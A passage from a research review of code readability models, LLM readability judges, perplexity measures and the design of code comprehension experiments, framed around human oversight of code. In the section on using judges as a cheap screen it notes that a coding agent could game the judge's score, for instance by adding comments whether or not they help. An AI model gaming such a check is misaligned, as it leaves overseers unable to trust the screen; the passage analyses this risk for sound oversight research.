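| Posnett and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Dorn | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mi and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Wang and Barr | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The models by Scalabrino and colleagues and by Mi and colleagues do well on the first three collections, which their developers used, and much worse on the last two. The neural network, which had been the most accurate, declines the most, while the simple three-feature formula declines less than its successors. On whole classes, counting statements predicts the ratings almost as well as any of the models (the sign is negative because people rate longer classes lower). So the models do not clearly predict ratings better than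 a line count, a problem they share with complexity metrics.

The last row is Wang and Barr's own model, which combines 11 features by linear regression. Four describe the surface of the code, such as the number of operators per line. Two measure how closely the code's names and operations are related in meaning. The other five use a language model, which assigns a probability p to each piece of text given what comes before it. The text's "surprisal", −log₂ p, is high when the text is unexpected. A vague or misleading name has higher surprisal than one that fits its context.

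Wang and Barr report an average correlation of 0.64 for this model when they train it on all but one of the collections and test it on the one left out. The three-feature formula averages 0.53. Part of the difference comes from a sixth collection of just 17 programs, rated by two people, on which the new model reaches 0.87. Without that collection and the student ratings that produced the older formula, the new model averages 0.57 and the formula 0.48. The improvement is still real, but Wang and Barr used all the collections to choose the model's features, so the test is not completely independent.

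The new model has a clearer advantage in a different test. Wang and Barr took 100 well-maintained Java classes and made each one worse in 13 ways, for example by removing comments or inserting unrelated code. A good model should lower its score each time. When they damaged the names, by shortening them or replacing them with unrelated words, the vocabulary-based model of Scalabrino and colleagues lowered its score in only 24% of cases. The three-feature formula did so in 33%, Dorn's model in 56% and the new model in 91%. No human raters checked that every change made the code less readable, but few people seem likely to prefer the garbled names.

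Models can also give high scores to hard-to-read code that nobody has deliberately damaged. Wang and Barr show a well-known compact function that calculates the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, but four of the older models ranked it above at least 74% of the rated code.

### What an average rating hides

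Every model so far predicts an average or majority opinion. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, show a four-line fragment with no indentation and names such as `xsp` and `jj_scanpos`. Some of the Virginia students gave it 5 and others gave it 1. Posnett and colleagues report that its average rating was low, but the average doesn't show that some students found the fragment highly readable.

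The usual statistics can hide such disagreement. Cronbach's alpha measures how reliable a group's average rating is, and it rises with the number of raters, so a high value doesn't mean that individual raters agree closely. Scalabrino and colleagues report an alpha of 0.96 for the student ratings. By the standard formula, 120 raters reach that value even if any two of them correlate at only 0.17, so the average can be reliable for the group and still predict one student's ratings poorly.

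To measure how well majority opinion matches individual judgments, Vitale and colleagues imagined a model that always gives a snippet its most common label. They treated ratings of 1 and 2 as "unreadable". On average, this ideal model would miss 51% of the Virginia snippets that a given student found unreadable, and 58% of the whole methods. Predicting the majority more accurately could not prevent these misses, because the model already does so perfectly. An overseer who relied on such a model to flag difficult code would often get no warning about code they would find unreadable.

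Vitale and colleagues then tried to predict individual opinions. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, three of a person's ratings as examples and asked it to label the remaining snippets as that person would. On the whole methods, GPT-4o found unreadable code about as well as a general model did. On the Virginia snippets, it found only 19% of those that a student considered unreadable, while the general model found 54%. GPT-4o had only three examples per person and is now an old model, so the experiment doesn't rule out personalised scores.

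However, inconsistent ratings may limit how well models can predict them, because a model can't learn a preference that a person doesn't apply consistently. Vitale and colleagues also drew 384 pairs of snippets from each collection, each pair with one person's ratings, and looked for anything in the code that could explain those ratings, including reasons they disagreed with. They found no explanation for 32% of the Virginia pairs and 23% of the others, though some of those raters may have had reasons that the researchers missed.

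### Ratings of AI-written code

The training data is also small and old. The Virginia students gave their ratings in 2008, and the 100 snippets total 769 lines, according to *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025). Researchers still use this data, for example in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026). In the early collections, the code most like research code is some of the CUDA in Dorn's survey, such as a fragment that updates a neural network's weights. Only 181 participants reported more than a year's experience with CUDA, too few for Dorn to determine what experienced CUDA programmers find readable.

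Sergeyuk and colleagues tested whether the models work on code that an AI system wrote. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo solve small programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 solutions that ran and had at most 50 lines. Before collecting ratings, they interviewed 15 developers about what makes code readable and condensed the answers into 12 aspects, such as naming and nesting. Then 390 programmers, who saw an average of seven solutions each, scored each solution on the 12 aspects and said whether it was readable.

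A majority found 93 of the solutions readable and 16 unreadable, and Sergeyuk and colleagues set aside the 11 on which opinion was split. They compared these verdicts with the models' using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model of Scalabrino and colleagues scored 0.325, the neural network 0.033, the three-feature formula −0.036 and Dorn's model −0.038. The formula called 118 of the 120 solutions readable, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which ones were readable. Its scores may still put the solutions in a somewhat sensible order, since its rank correlation was 0.32 on the JetBrains snippets in Wang and Barr's comparison, which appear to be the same solutions.

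These coefficients are imprecise because only 16 solutions were unreadable. Agreement among the programmers was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 against the usual minimum of 0.667. This is partly because the large majority of solutions were readable, but disagreement among the programmers still limits how closely any model can match their ratings.

Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* by asking ten Java developers at JetBrains to rate 30 of the solutions. This time all the developers rated the same code, and their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.78. This coefficient is not directly comparable with the earlier one, and some of the difference may be due to every developer having rated every solution. Sergeyuk and colleagues also suggest that the ten agreed because they had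 worked on a shared codebase and were used to the same conventions. If so, a model trained on one team's ratings could reflect that team's preferences better than any general model, but its scores might be of little use to other teams.

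## Can a language model judge readability in place of people?

Collecting new ratings for every team and every kind of code would be slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing human raters with large language models. The simplest method is to ask a model for a rating, which makes it an LLM judge. Another is to measure how well the model predicts the code, on the theory that code that is hard for a model to predict will also surprise a person. A third is to test whether the model understands the code, as one would test a human reader. All three methods assume that code that is clear to a model is also clear to people.

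### Asking for a rating

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoReEval, a benchmark built from 656 snippets in the three early collections of ratings. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored each snippet from 0 to 20 and gave a short reason. Varying the prompts and settings produced more than 1.4 million scores.

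The models rated 65% of the snippets readable, while people rated 44% readable. In Java, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with people's ratings, slightly below the 0.27 for an older readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues. In Python and CUDA, the correlation was about zero.

Newer models do better. Wang and Barr gave CoReEval's best simple prompt to GPT-6.1 Sol and averaged three answers per snippet. The correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.21 on the Virginia students' snippets to 0.76 on the 17 programs with only two raters. GPT-6.1 Sol beat every readability model on whole Java classes (0.65) and the JetBrains snippets (0.60). If we again leave out the Virginia snippets and the 17 programs, its average correlation is 0.57, level with Wang and Barr's own model and higher than the three-feature formula. A current language model can therefore, without any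 training on ratings, rank code about as well as the best purpose-built model.

A model's readability score depends on the prompt. In CoReEval, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.57 with a plain request and 3.92 when the prompt told the model to simulate a panel of three experts. The simulated panel's ratings were also further from people's, with an average error of 1.04 points instead of 0.89. Scores can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* found variation between repeated runs in 9% to 15% of cases.

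Ouédraogo and colleagues also tried replacing general criteria in the prompt, such as naming and indentation, with six that developers had said were important. For ordinary Java code, the share of the models' explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%, and the share that mentioned the code's goal rose from 7% to 70%. But across the whole benchmark, the models' ratings came no closer to people's, and scores for the same snippet varied more from model to model. An explanation that covers all the right points may just repeat the prompt, so it is a poor reason to trust the score.

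### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

A correlation of 0.5 with human ratings is more impressive the less people agree with one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) therefore compared language model judges with individual people in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using 124 of the whole Java methods in CoReEval, each rated by the same nine computer science students. The students' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.23. Mistral Large, the best judge in the original study, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, so it seems to agree with the students better than they agree with one another.

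That comparison is unfair to the students. Suppose they rate a method 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Two students picked at random differ by 1.3 points on average, but a judge that answers 3 matches the median exactly. Taking a median (or an average) cancels out much of the raters' individual taste, which makes it an easier target than another person's rating. He and colleagues gave the students the same kind of target:

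1. Set one student aside and take the median of the other eight students' ratings for each method.
2. Pair the ratings of the student set aside with those medians.
3. Do the same for each of the nine students, which gives 1,116 pairs.
4. Calculate alpha over all the pairs.

The result is 0.40, so Mistral Large does worse than a held-out student, but the difference is not statistically significant. The table gives the same comparison for newer judges, and results for the 59 methods on which at least five of the nine students gave the median rating.

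| Rater | Alpha, all 124 methods | Alpha, 59 methods with most agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out student | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Over all the methods, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did significantly worse than a held-out student. The last two rows are systems that combine several judgments from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. SE-Jury merges the results of different judging strategies, and CodeVisionary has several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. Neither differed significantly from a held-out student in the main comparison. CodeVisionary did significantly better than the student when He and colleagues scored both against the same eight ratings, but this compares several agents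 with one person. Both systems also did much worse at judging how well commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) explain the reason for a change, so their readability results need to be replicated on other code.

A judge can also look better than people when researchers select items because certain raters disagree on them, since this makes those raters look bad next to anyone else. In ratings of code summaries, He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than the human raters on the summaries they disagreed about most. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's role and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that human had a similar lead.

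These alphas are hard to reconcile with the rank correlation of 0.49 that Wang and Barr found between GPT-6.1 Sol and the students on the full set of 200 methods. The models, samples and statistics all differ. A judge that ranked methods in the same order as the students but rated each one a point higher would have a perfect rank correlation but an alpha below 1, so leniency may explain part of the gap. He and colleagues also used a second measure, based on the distance between scores, in which random scoring gets 0 and human agreement gets 1. The three frontier models scored between 0.85 and 0.88, with margins of error that included the human level. The students disagreed so much that human scoring was not far from random scoring, and 124 such methods are too few to show which judge is best.

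### Measuring surprise

A language model can also serve as an instrument without offering an opinion. Perplexity summarises how unexpected the model finds a snippet, by turning the average surprisal s of the snippet's n tokens (words, symbols or parts of them) into a single number:

perplexity = 2^((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, each token has a surprisal of 3 bits and the perplexity is 8, the same as if each token were drawn from eight equally likely options.

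Abdelsalam and colleagues had found that perplexity at particular tokens rises with signs of confusion in readers' eye movements and brain activity. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tested whether this works for whole snippets. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to score code from three sources:

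- For 50 Java methods on which people had answered questions, the rank correlation between perplexity and difficulty was 0.18.
- For 20 Python and JavaScript functions whose output students had tried to predict, it was 0.26.
- For 171 methods that programmers had changed after a reviewer asked for more understandable code, the old version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of cases, no better than a coin toss.

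Neither correlation was statistically significant, but samples of 50 and 20 are too small to rule out a modest one. The before-and-after comparison is therefore the stronger evidence against perplexity. Using the most surprising token instead of the average did not help.

One cause is that a few extreme tokens dominate the score. Some of them are in conditions or loops that might well confuse a person, but others are rare names, unusual constants or punctuation. Tokens near the start of a snippet also tend to be surprising because the model has little context for them. The human data is noisy too. On half of the Java methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct, so it is unclear whether those methods are easy or hard. When Rong and colleagues kept only the clearer cases, median perplexity correlated positively with difficulty on the Java methods and negatively on the other functions,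 with all nine models they tried.

Surprisal is more useful when researchers measure it separately for different parts of the code. Wang and Barr's readability model measures it for names, constants, assigned values and declarations. When they removed the surprisal features, the model's average correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.55. It also detected only 74% of the damage they had deliberately done to Java classes, down from 94%.

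Even a measure that located perplexity precisely within a program would detect only unusual code. Converting raw scores into probabilities twice is a common mistake in training scripts, so a model that has seen many scripts containing it would probably assign it low perplexity. A correct but original algorithm could have much higher perplexity.

### Testing the model as a reader

In a separate study, Rong and colleagues asked whether models understand the same code that people do. They returned to Scalabrino and colleagues' Java methods and had nine models answer the same multiple-choice questions as the human readers. This requires somebody to write questions for every new piece of code, so they also devised an automatic measure, semantic self-consistency. A model writes k summaries of what a program is for, and the score is the average similarity between them:

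SSC = (2 / (k(k − 1))) × Σ M(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are two of the summaries, the sum runs over every pair, and M is a similarity score calculated by another language model. If three summaries have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, SSC is 0.8. The idea is that a model's summaries of a program will be similar if it understands the program and vary if it doesn't.

Rong and colleagues generated 50 summaries per program, used half to set a threshold and scored the other half. They chose a threshold that about 90% of programs would pass, so a pass means only that a program is not among the most confusing tenth for that model. A model can also give the same wrong summary every time. To catch this, they tried comparing the summaries with one written by a stronger model, and asking a stronger model whether each summary was correct. The stronger models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini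 2.5 Pro.

They conclude that models' understanding aligns best with that of professional developers, followed by doctoral, master's and undergraduate students. Their main evidence is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "understandable" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of understandable cases that are judged understandable). With the reference summaries, F1 was 86.4% for professionals and 59.2% for undergraduates.

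Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because seven of the nine models had the same scores as one another in every group. A rater that labeled every case understandable would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of cases that people understood. The reported scores match what such a rater would get if professionals understood 76% of the cases and undergraduates 42%. Much of the models' apparent alignment with professionals may therefore show only that professionals understood more code than undergraduates did.

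AUC is a better guide, since such a rater would score 0.5. Across all readers, self-consistency had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.53, about the level of guessing. The reference-summary method reached 0.59 to 0.71 for professionals, depending on the model, but stayed near 0.5 for undergraduates and master's students. The figures for professionals probably overstate performance, because each was taken at the threshold that gave that model its best result. They still suggest some real overlap between what models and professionals find hard.

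Telling the model to act as a student may not fix its mismatch with students. When Rong and colleagues began prompts with roles such as "You are a bachelor's student", the match with each group did not reliably improve. CoReEval also found little difference in ratings, which averaged 3.75 from a "student" and 3.77 from a "senior engineer", although its student was a specialist in code quality and hardly a beginner. A role prompt can change a model's tone, but it does not remove what the model has learned about library functions. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may imitate students better, but researchers would have to compare them with real students.

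### When the model knows more than the reader

An overseer cares most about code that the judge understands and they do not. According to figures from Rong and colleagues' question test, GPT-4o answered at least half of the questions correctly in about 95% of cases, while people did so in 57%. Because the model nearly always passes, its results cannot separate the code that people understand from the code they don't. The test would be even less informative with a stronger model.

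The same problem may affect ratings. In CoReEval, the gap between models and people was widest for CUDA, the language that fewest raters knew well. Models called 49% of the CUDA snippets readable and people called 16% readable, a gap of 33 percentage points, compared with 19 for Java and 16 for Python. This is what one would expect if differences in knowledge contributed to the gap, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the models' ranking of Python code was no better.

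One of the Virginia snippets shows how this might work. Its first statement calls the function `changeSelection` with a row number, a zero, and the value `false` twice. The students gave the snippet an average of 2.6 out of 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20. Readers who know Java's library for building windows and tables will recognise the two `false` values as settings for how a new selection affects the old one, but others have to look them up. According to Wang and Barr, GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the unexplained values, a one-letter name and a long final call, but hardly reduced its score. Its list of problems would have been more useful to a reader than its rating.

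When research code leaves something unexplained, a model judge can often fill the gap with knowledge that a human reader lacks. If the judge is a version of the model that wrote the code, it will probably also share that model's habits and assumptions. A high rating then shows that the code is clear to a reader with that knowledge, but someone still has to check whether the human overseer has it.

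### Judges as a cheap screen

A low rating is more informative than a high one. If a model trained on a function's language and libraries rates it as hard to read, a person who knows less about them will probably struggle too. None of these studies tests that inference directly, but it is a reasonable argument for using model ratings to decide which code people should look at first. A rating in Wang and Barr's tests took about 1,250 tokens in total, so a team could have a model rate every function in every change, which would be too much work for people.

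Language model judges also usually lower their scores when code gets worse. In Wang and Barr's test with deliberately damaged classes, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score for 95.5% of the altered Java versions and 92.7% of the Python ones. In Java, it detected 99% of the damaged names, which every complexity metric would miss, but only 75% of the rewritten expressions, such as decimal numbers converted to base 16 or conditions turned around.

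This suggests comparing the score of each changed function with that of its previous version and sending any function whose score drops sharply to a person. But Wang and Barr point out that much of the damage in the test was obvious. Every altered version was also meant to be worse, so the results don't show how often a judge lowers its score after a harmless change. Too many false alarms would take up the human attention that this check is supposed to save.

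A coding agent that could see the score could also game the screen. Removing comments lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score in 91% of the Java classes, so the agent might learn to add comments whether or not they helped anyone. To find out how much confusing code gets through, a team would have to test whether people understand a random sample of the functions that the judge passed.

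## How do experimenters test whether someone has understood code?

Experimenters have to choose some code, people to read it, a task for those readers and a way of scoring the task. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) examined these choices in 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019 and found no two designs alike.

The median study had 34 participants and a pool of nine snippets. Nearly half the studies used Java. Researchers most often wrote the snippets themselves, and only three studies used proprietary code from industry. In 69 of the studies, every participant saw every condition, for example some code with full words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. Because the same people were in every condition, a difference between conditions can't arise just because one group had better readers. Participants usually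 then answered questions about the code, and researchers took fast, correct answers as a sign of good understanding.

Wyrich and colleagues suspect that part of the variety comes from researchers being unsure what to measure. Most didn't define understanding, so their tasks had to serve as the definition. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) concludes that anyone combining results can't know which studies were meant to measure the same thing.

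### Tasks and measures

The table lists common tasks, with an example of each for the `scale` function, which returns a multiplier for a change to a neural network's weights. The counts up to 2019 come from the mapping study by Wyrich and colleagues, and Arvan and colleagues extended them to March 2026. One study can use several tasks.

| Task | Example for `scale` | Studies to 2019 | Studies to March 2026 |
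|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | Can the result ever exceed 1? | 33 | 37 |
| Predict the output | What does it return if `step` is 500, `warmup` 100, `norm` 10 and `limit` 1? | 26 | 30 |
| Summarise the code | What does this function do? | 22 | 25 |
| Rate the code | How easy is it to understand, from 1 to 5? | 10 | 13 |
| Find a bug | Which line is wrong? | 7 | 9 |
| Recall the code | Write the function out from memory. | 7 | 7 |
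| Compare snippets | Is the nested or the early-return version easier? | 4 | 5 |
| Fix a bug | Correct the faulty line. | 3 | 4 |
| Extend the code | Make the multiplier shrink again late in training. | 3 | 4 |

Experimenters usually measure correctness, as 80 of the studies up to March 2026 did. Fifty measured time, 37 collected subjective ratings, and 30 recorded physical responses such as eye movements or brain activity.

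Experimenters ask different kinds of questions about code to test whether someone has understood it. Arvan and colleagues sorted 111 questions from earlier studies and found 34 that required the reader to run the code in their head and 27 about the purpose of the program or some part of it. Another 30 concerned only the program's structure, such as the number of loops, which a reader can count without knowing what the program does.

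Many researchers also test only a narrow range of skills. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code. In 37% of them, participants needed only one cognitive skill, such as tracing or remembering. Nine of the 54 relied entirely on participants' opinions.

### What each task demands

Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, sorts tasks by the level of understanding they require. He classes predicting a program's output as interpretation if the code stays on the screen, because a reader can carry out the instructions one at a time without knowing what they are for. If the code disappears before the question appears, he classes the task as comprehension, because the reader must already have formed an idea of what the code does.

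In the faulty version of `scale`, the division is upside down. A reader who answers "10" to the question in the table has traced this version correctly but may not have noticed the bug. If the experimenter sets `step` to 50 instead of 500, the correct and faulty versions both return 0.5, and the reader never has to look at the faulty line. A correct prediction is therefore evidence about only one path through the code.

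Summarising code requires understanding its purpose, but a reader can sometimes infer that from a function's name alone. Researchers also have to grade the summaries, and they can disagree even after practising. Feitelson describes a marking key for a program that counts words in a text, with a third of the points each for saying that it counts occurrences, that it prints each distinct word, and that the count appears next to the word. On Arvan and colleagues' team, pairs of researchers practised on a shared sample before grading students' summaries from 1 to 5, but their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.57.

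Recall tasks go back to experiments in which expert chess players memorised real positions easily but random ones badly. Wyrich and colleagues consider recall tasks poorly suited to measuring comprehension, because a reader can memorise a text without understanding it, or understand it and forget the wording. An experienced programmer who understood what the faulty `scale` was meant to do might well write `limit / norm` from habit, and this would count as a recall error even though the code is correct.

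Finding a bug is the task closest to what an overseer does, but how much understanding it takes depends on the bug. Feitelson points out that a reader can often skim the code and find a missing value that will crash the program, but must know what a formula is for to see that it is wrong. If a programmer had left the limit out of `scale`, no line would look wrong, and a reader would notice the omission only if they expected a limit.

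Wyrich and colleagues object to testing comprehension by asking people to fix, restructure or extend code, because these tasks also measure problem-solving. That is a fair objection if the aim is to isolate comprehension, but an overseer also needs to solve problems, so the mixture may be an advantage when testing for oversight. A more serious worry is that participants take shortcuts. Feitelson notes that they can move a block of code into a new function mechanically. He also cites a multiple-choice memory test that listed `full_pathname` alongside slightly altered versions of it, such as `full_mathname`. The altered versions were not sensible names, so participants could choose the right one without having read the code.

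### Fourteen proxies and an expert panel

Arvan and colleagues tested how well 14 proxies agree with the judgment of experienced engineers. They searched large, active Java projects for self-contained methods of 18 to 22 lines that used only Java's standard library. They found 21 and kept eight after removing near-duplicates. They deleted comments that might give answers away but kept the original names.

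Five engineers, each with at least ten years of professional experience, then ranked the eight methods by difficulty:

1. Each engineer wrote a summary of every method, ranked the methods alone and gave reasons.
2. The engineers saw one another's rankings and reasons without names, along with a list of the points on which they disagreed, and ranked the methods again.
3. They discussed the remaining disagreements in an anonymous online forum and could revise their rankings once more.

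Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankers don't agree at all and 1 when their rankings are identical, rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then 0.93. At least two engineers contradicted each other on 13 of the 28 possible pairs of methods after the first round, and on four after the third.

Separately, 44 computer science undergraduates worked through the same methods in random order, with the code always visible. One of the methods was `isValidProjectName`, which all the engineers ranked or tied as the easiest. The students first read it and then answered four kinds of question, also in random order:

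- Function: what does the method do?
- Output: what does it return for the name `al_`, if the maximum length is 10 and the set of valid characters contains the underscore, the hyphen and the full stop?
- Syntax: does the constant `MAX_NAME_LENGTH` appear in a conditional expression?
- Rating: how easy or difficult was the method to understand, and how easy or difficult was the task?

For each proxy, the researchers averaged the students' results, ranked the eight methods accordingly, and compared this ranking with the average expert ranking. These are some of the results, with the signs arranged so that a positive tau always means agreement:

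| Proxy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Time on the output question | 0.86 |
| Time on the output question, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write the summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the method was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time on the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on the syntax question | −0.37 |

The project-name example suggests why the output question did so much better than the syntax question. A student has to apply the method's rules for a valid name to work out what happens to `al_`, but can answer the syntax question just by finding one constant and checking whether it is inside a condition. The function question is also weak here, because the name `isValidProjectName` nearly gives the answer.

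Arvan and colleagues conclude that researchers can approximate difficulty by timing students on output questions, but should distrust findings that depend on syntax questions. They cite a 2016 experiment that used yes-or-no questions about the structure of code to test whether richer visual displays help people understand it. The displays may only have made the structure easier to spot.

### What eight methods can show

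The eight methods form 28 pairs. A tau of 0.86 means that the students' times and the experts' ranking disagreed on two of those pairs, while a tau of 0.50 corresponds to about seven disagreements. The best proxy therefore matched the experts on only about five more pairs than an ordinary difficulty rating did.

With so few methods, chance can produce large correlations. If two rankings of eight items are unrelated, tau will be at least 0.5 or at most -0.5 about 11% of the time. Five of the 14 proxies were statistically significant on their own, but testing 14 proxies makes false positives more likely. Under the common Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, only time on the output question would remain significant. There is good evidence that this proxy tracks the experts' ranking, but only weak evidence that it does so better than the next few proxies.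 The negative figures for syntax questions can't be distinguished from zero.

Arvan and colleagues found that the order of the proxies stayed much the same when they used each expert's ranking separately or combined the rankings in other ways. Results from the two universities where they recruited students also largely agreed. These checks make it unlikely that one unusual expert or group of students produced the result, but they all used the same eight methods. Each method also had only one output question, and how long a question takes depends on the input as well as the code.

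The study also doesn't establish which proxy best detects correct understanding, and testing more methods would not fix this. The experts ranked the methods by how difficult they were to understand, so a proxy scores well if it reflects difficulty. Time does, since people spend longer on what they find hard. But an overseer also wants to know whether a reader's idea of the code is correct, which the expert ranking doesn't measure. A reader who quickly and confidently misreads a function would make it look easy. Among correct answers only, time still had a tau of 0.79, so mistakes don't explain the result.

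A better standard for oversight would be a consequence of understanding, such as whether readers who score well on a test also stop a faulty training run. None of the 95 studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed examined how understanding code affects anything else.

### Speed and accuracy

People can answer faster by checking less, so neither time nor accuracy means much without the other. *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) reports that professionals took longer than students and did better in the experiments by Scalabrino and colleagues. Judged by time alone, the professionals would have appeared to understand less. Other experiments that Chin and Holmes reviewed found no correlation between time and correctness.

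Time and errors may respond to different features of code. Feitelson describes an experiment in which loops that counted down took slightly longer to understand than ordinary loops, while loops that started or stopped at an unusual value caused more errors. He and his colleagues suggested that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise. If so, errors matter more for oversight, because a reader who doesn't notice that a loop stops one step early has no reason to slow down.

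Some researchers combine the two into one number. Feitelson's group has divided correctness by time, which gives a rate of correct answers. Scalabrino and colleagues instead used the time saved relative to the slowest participant:

score = (share of answers correct) × (1 − time / longest time)

A reader who answers everything correctly in half the time the slowest reader took scores 0.5. The slowest reader scores 0 even if every answer is right, so a careful overseer would do badly on this measure. One extremely slow participant also raises everyone else's score.

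The time participants take also changes over a session. Arvan and colleagues' students spent about 16 seconds less on each successive method, probably because they were getting used to the format, and their accuracy did not fall significantly. Showing the methods in random order spreads this effect evenly across them. Yet Wyrich and colleagues found no sign of a randomised or balanced order in about a third of the studies in which every participant saw every condition.

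### Prior knowledge and student readers

One of the methods that the engineers found hardest, `atan2`, converts the coordinates of a point into an angle. It divides `y` by `x`, stores the result as `n`, and tests whether `n` differs from itself (`n != n`). In floating-point arithmetic, this is true only for a special value called "not a number", which comes from dividing zero by zero. A student who knows this has an easier task than one who doesn't.

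Arvan and colleagues found that students who reported more relevant background knowledge wrote better summaries. Students who considered themselves stronger programmers than their classmates did better on both summaries and output questions, but years of Java experience made no clear difference. None of these traits had a clear effect on how long students took, which is a point in favour of timing as a measure of understanding, at least among students as similar as these.

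Familiar code causes a related problem. If an experimenter uses a textbook sorting routine, readers may recognise it without reading it, and if the experimenter changes a line, they may miss the change. Feitelson makes a similar criticism of Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment, which used programs that broke conventions. One program used the name `max` for the smallest value, and the only clue to the variable's real purpose was that it started at a large number. The name contradicted the code, so the mistakes may show that a false name misleads people, rather than that experts depend on conventions in general.

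In the mapping study, 54% of the papers used only students and fewer than 10% used only professionals. Wyrich and colleagues complain that authors routinely list the use of students as a limitation without explaining which trait of students would change the result. Differences in skill can also distort comparisons within an experiment. Of 25 studies that assigned each condition to a separate group, only six balanced the groups by skill or experience.

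Arvan and colleagues found that students' times put the eight methods in nearly the same order as the engineers did. But tau compares only the orders, so it would be the same if every student had taken twice as long. Experiments on students may therefore be good enough to show which of two functions is harder to understand, but they can't show whether a laboratory's own staff would understand either one.

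### Hints given before reading

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) tested whether it affects judgments of code. They gave 43 students three Java methods and displayed a made-up difficulty score beside each. About half the students saw a score of 4 out of 10, and the rest saw 8. Both groups rated the same methods, but the students who saw 4 rated them 5.1 on average, and those who saw 8 rated them 6.9.

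The students also predicted what the methods would return. Both groups averaged 0.37 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. The false score changed what students thought of the code but had no visible effect on how well they understood it, although 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) reports a larger experiment in which participants got the hint before they saw any code. The researchers told some of the 206 students and 50 professionals that an expert system had rated the code 3 out of 10 for difficulty, told others the rating was 8, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then rated either an easy method or a hard one, which searched for the longest palindrome in a text. Students rated the hard method 4.7 on average after the low hint, 5.3 with no hint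 and 6.2 after the high hint.

The overall effect of the hints was statistically significant but smaller than the effect of the code itself. It was less consistent on the easy method, where the students' median rating was 2 whatever they had been told, and the highest average came from those given no hint. Wyrich and colleagues conclude that the hints influenced professionals as much as students, but they had little data for this comparison. Only two professionals rated the easy method after the high hint, and only five rated the hard method after the low one.

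Still, the two experiments together are a good reason to hide scores from readers until they have given their own judgment. An LLM judge's rating displayed next to a change in a review tool closely resembles the made-up score, and reviewers who then call the code easy may partly be repeating the rating. Answers to questions about the code seem less susceptible to this influence than opinions. Expert panels are also susceptible. Arvan and colleagues' engineers saw one another's rankings before revising their own, so some of the rise in agreement from 0.74 to 0.93 may have come from anchoring rather than better arguments.

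### Short, self-contained code

Experimenters keep snippets small because participants have only an hour or so, and because a long program varies in so many ways that nobody can tell which of them caused a result. In the mapping study, 19 papers required code that worked without outside context, ten avoided code that needed specialist knowledge, and 15 removed meaningful names, comments or other clues to force people to read line by line.

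These precautions also remove much of what makes research code hard to oversee, such as its dependence on data, settings and library functions defined elsewhere. Feitelson stresses that understanding a system includes knowing how its parts interact and why its designers arranged them that way, knowledge that builds up over time. He cites a study in which graduate students changed programs of about 100,000 lines, and a proposal to hire professionals for days or months. Both require far more resources than showing nine snippets to 34 people.

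The code and the task also have to suit each other. Feitelson compares a 1983 experiment, which found that indentation had some effect, with a later replication that found none. Participants in the original read a 102-line program and answered questions such as whether all the variables were global, which required finding where functions began. Those in the replication read 17-line functions and predicted what the code would print, so they had much less use for indentation.

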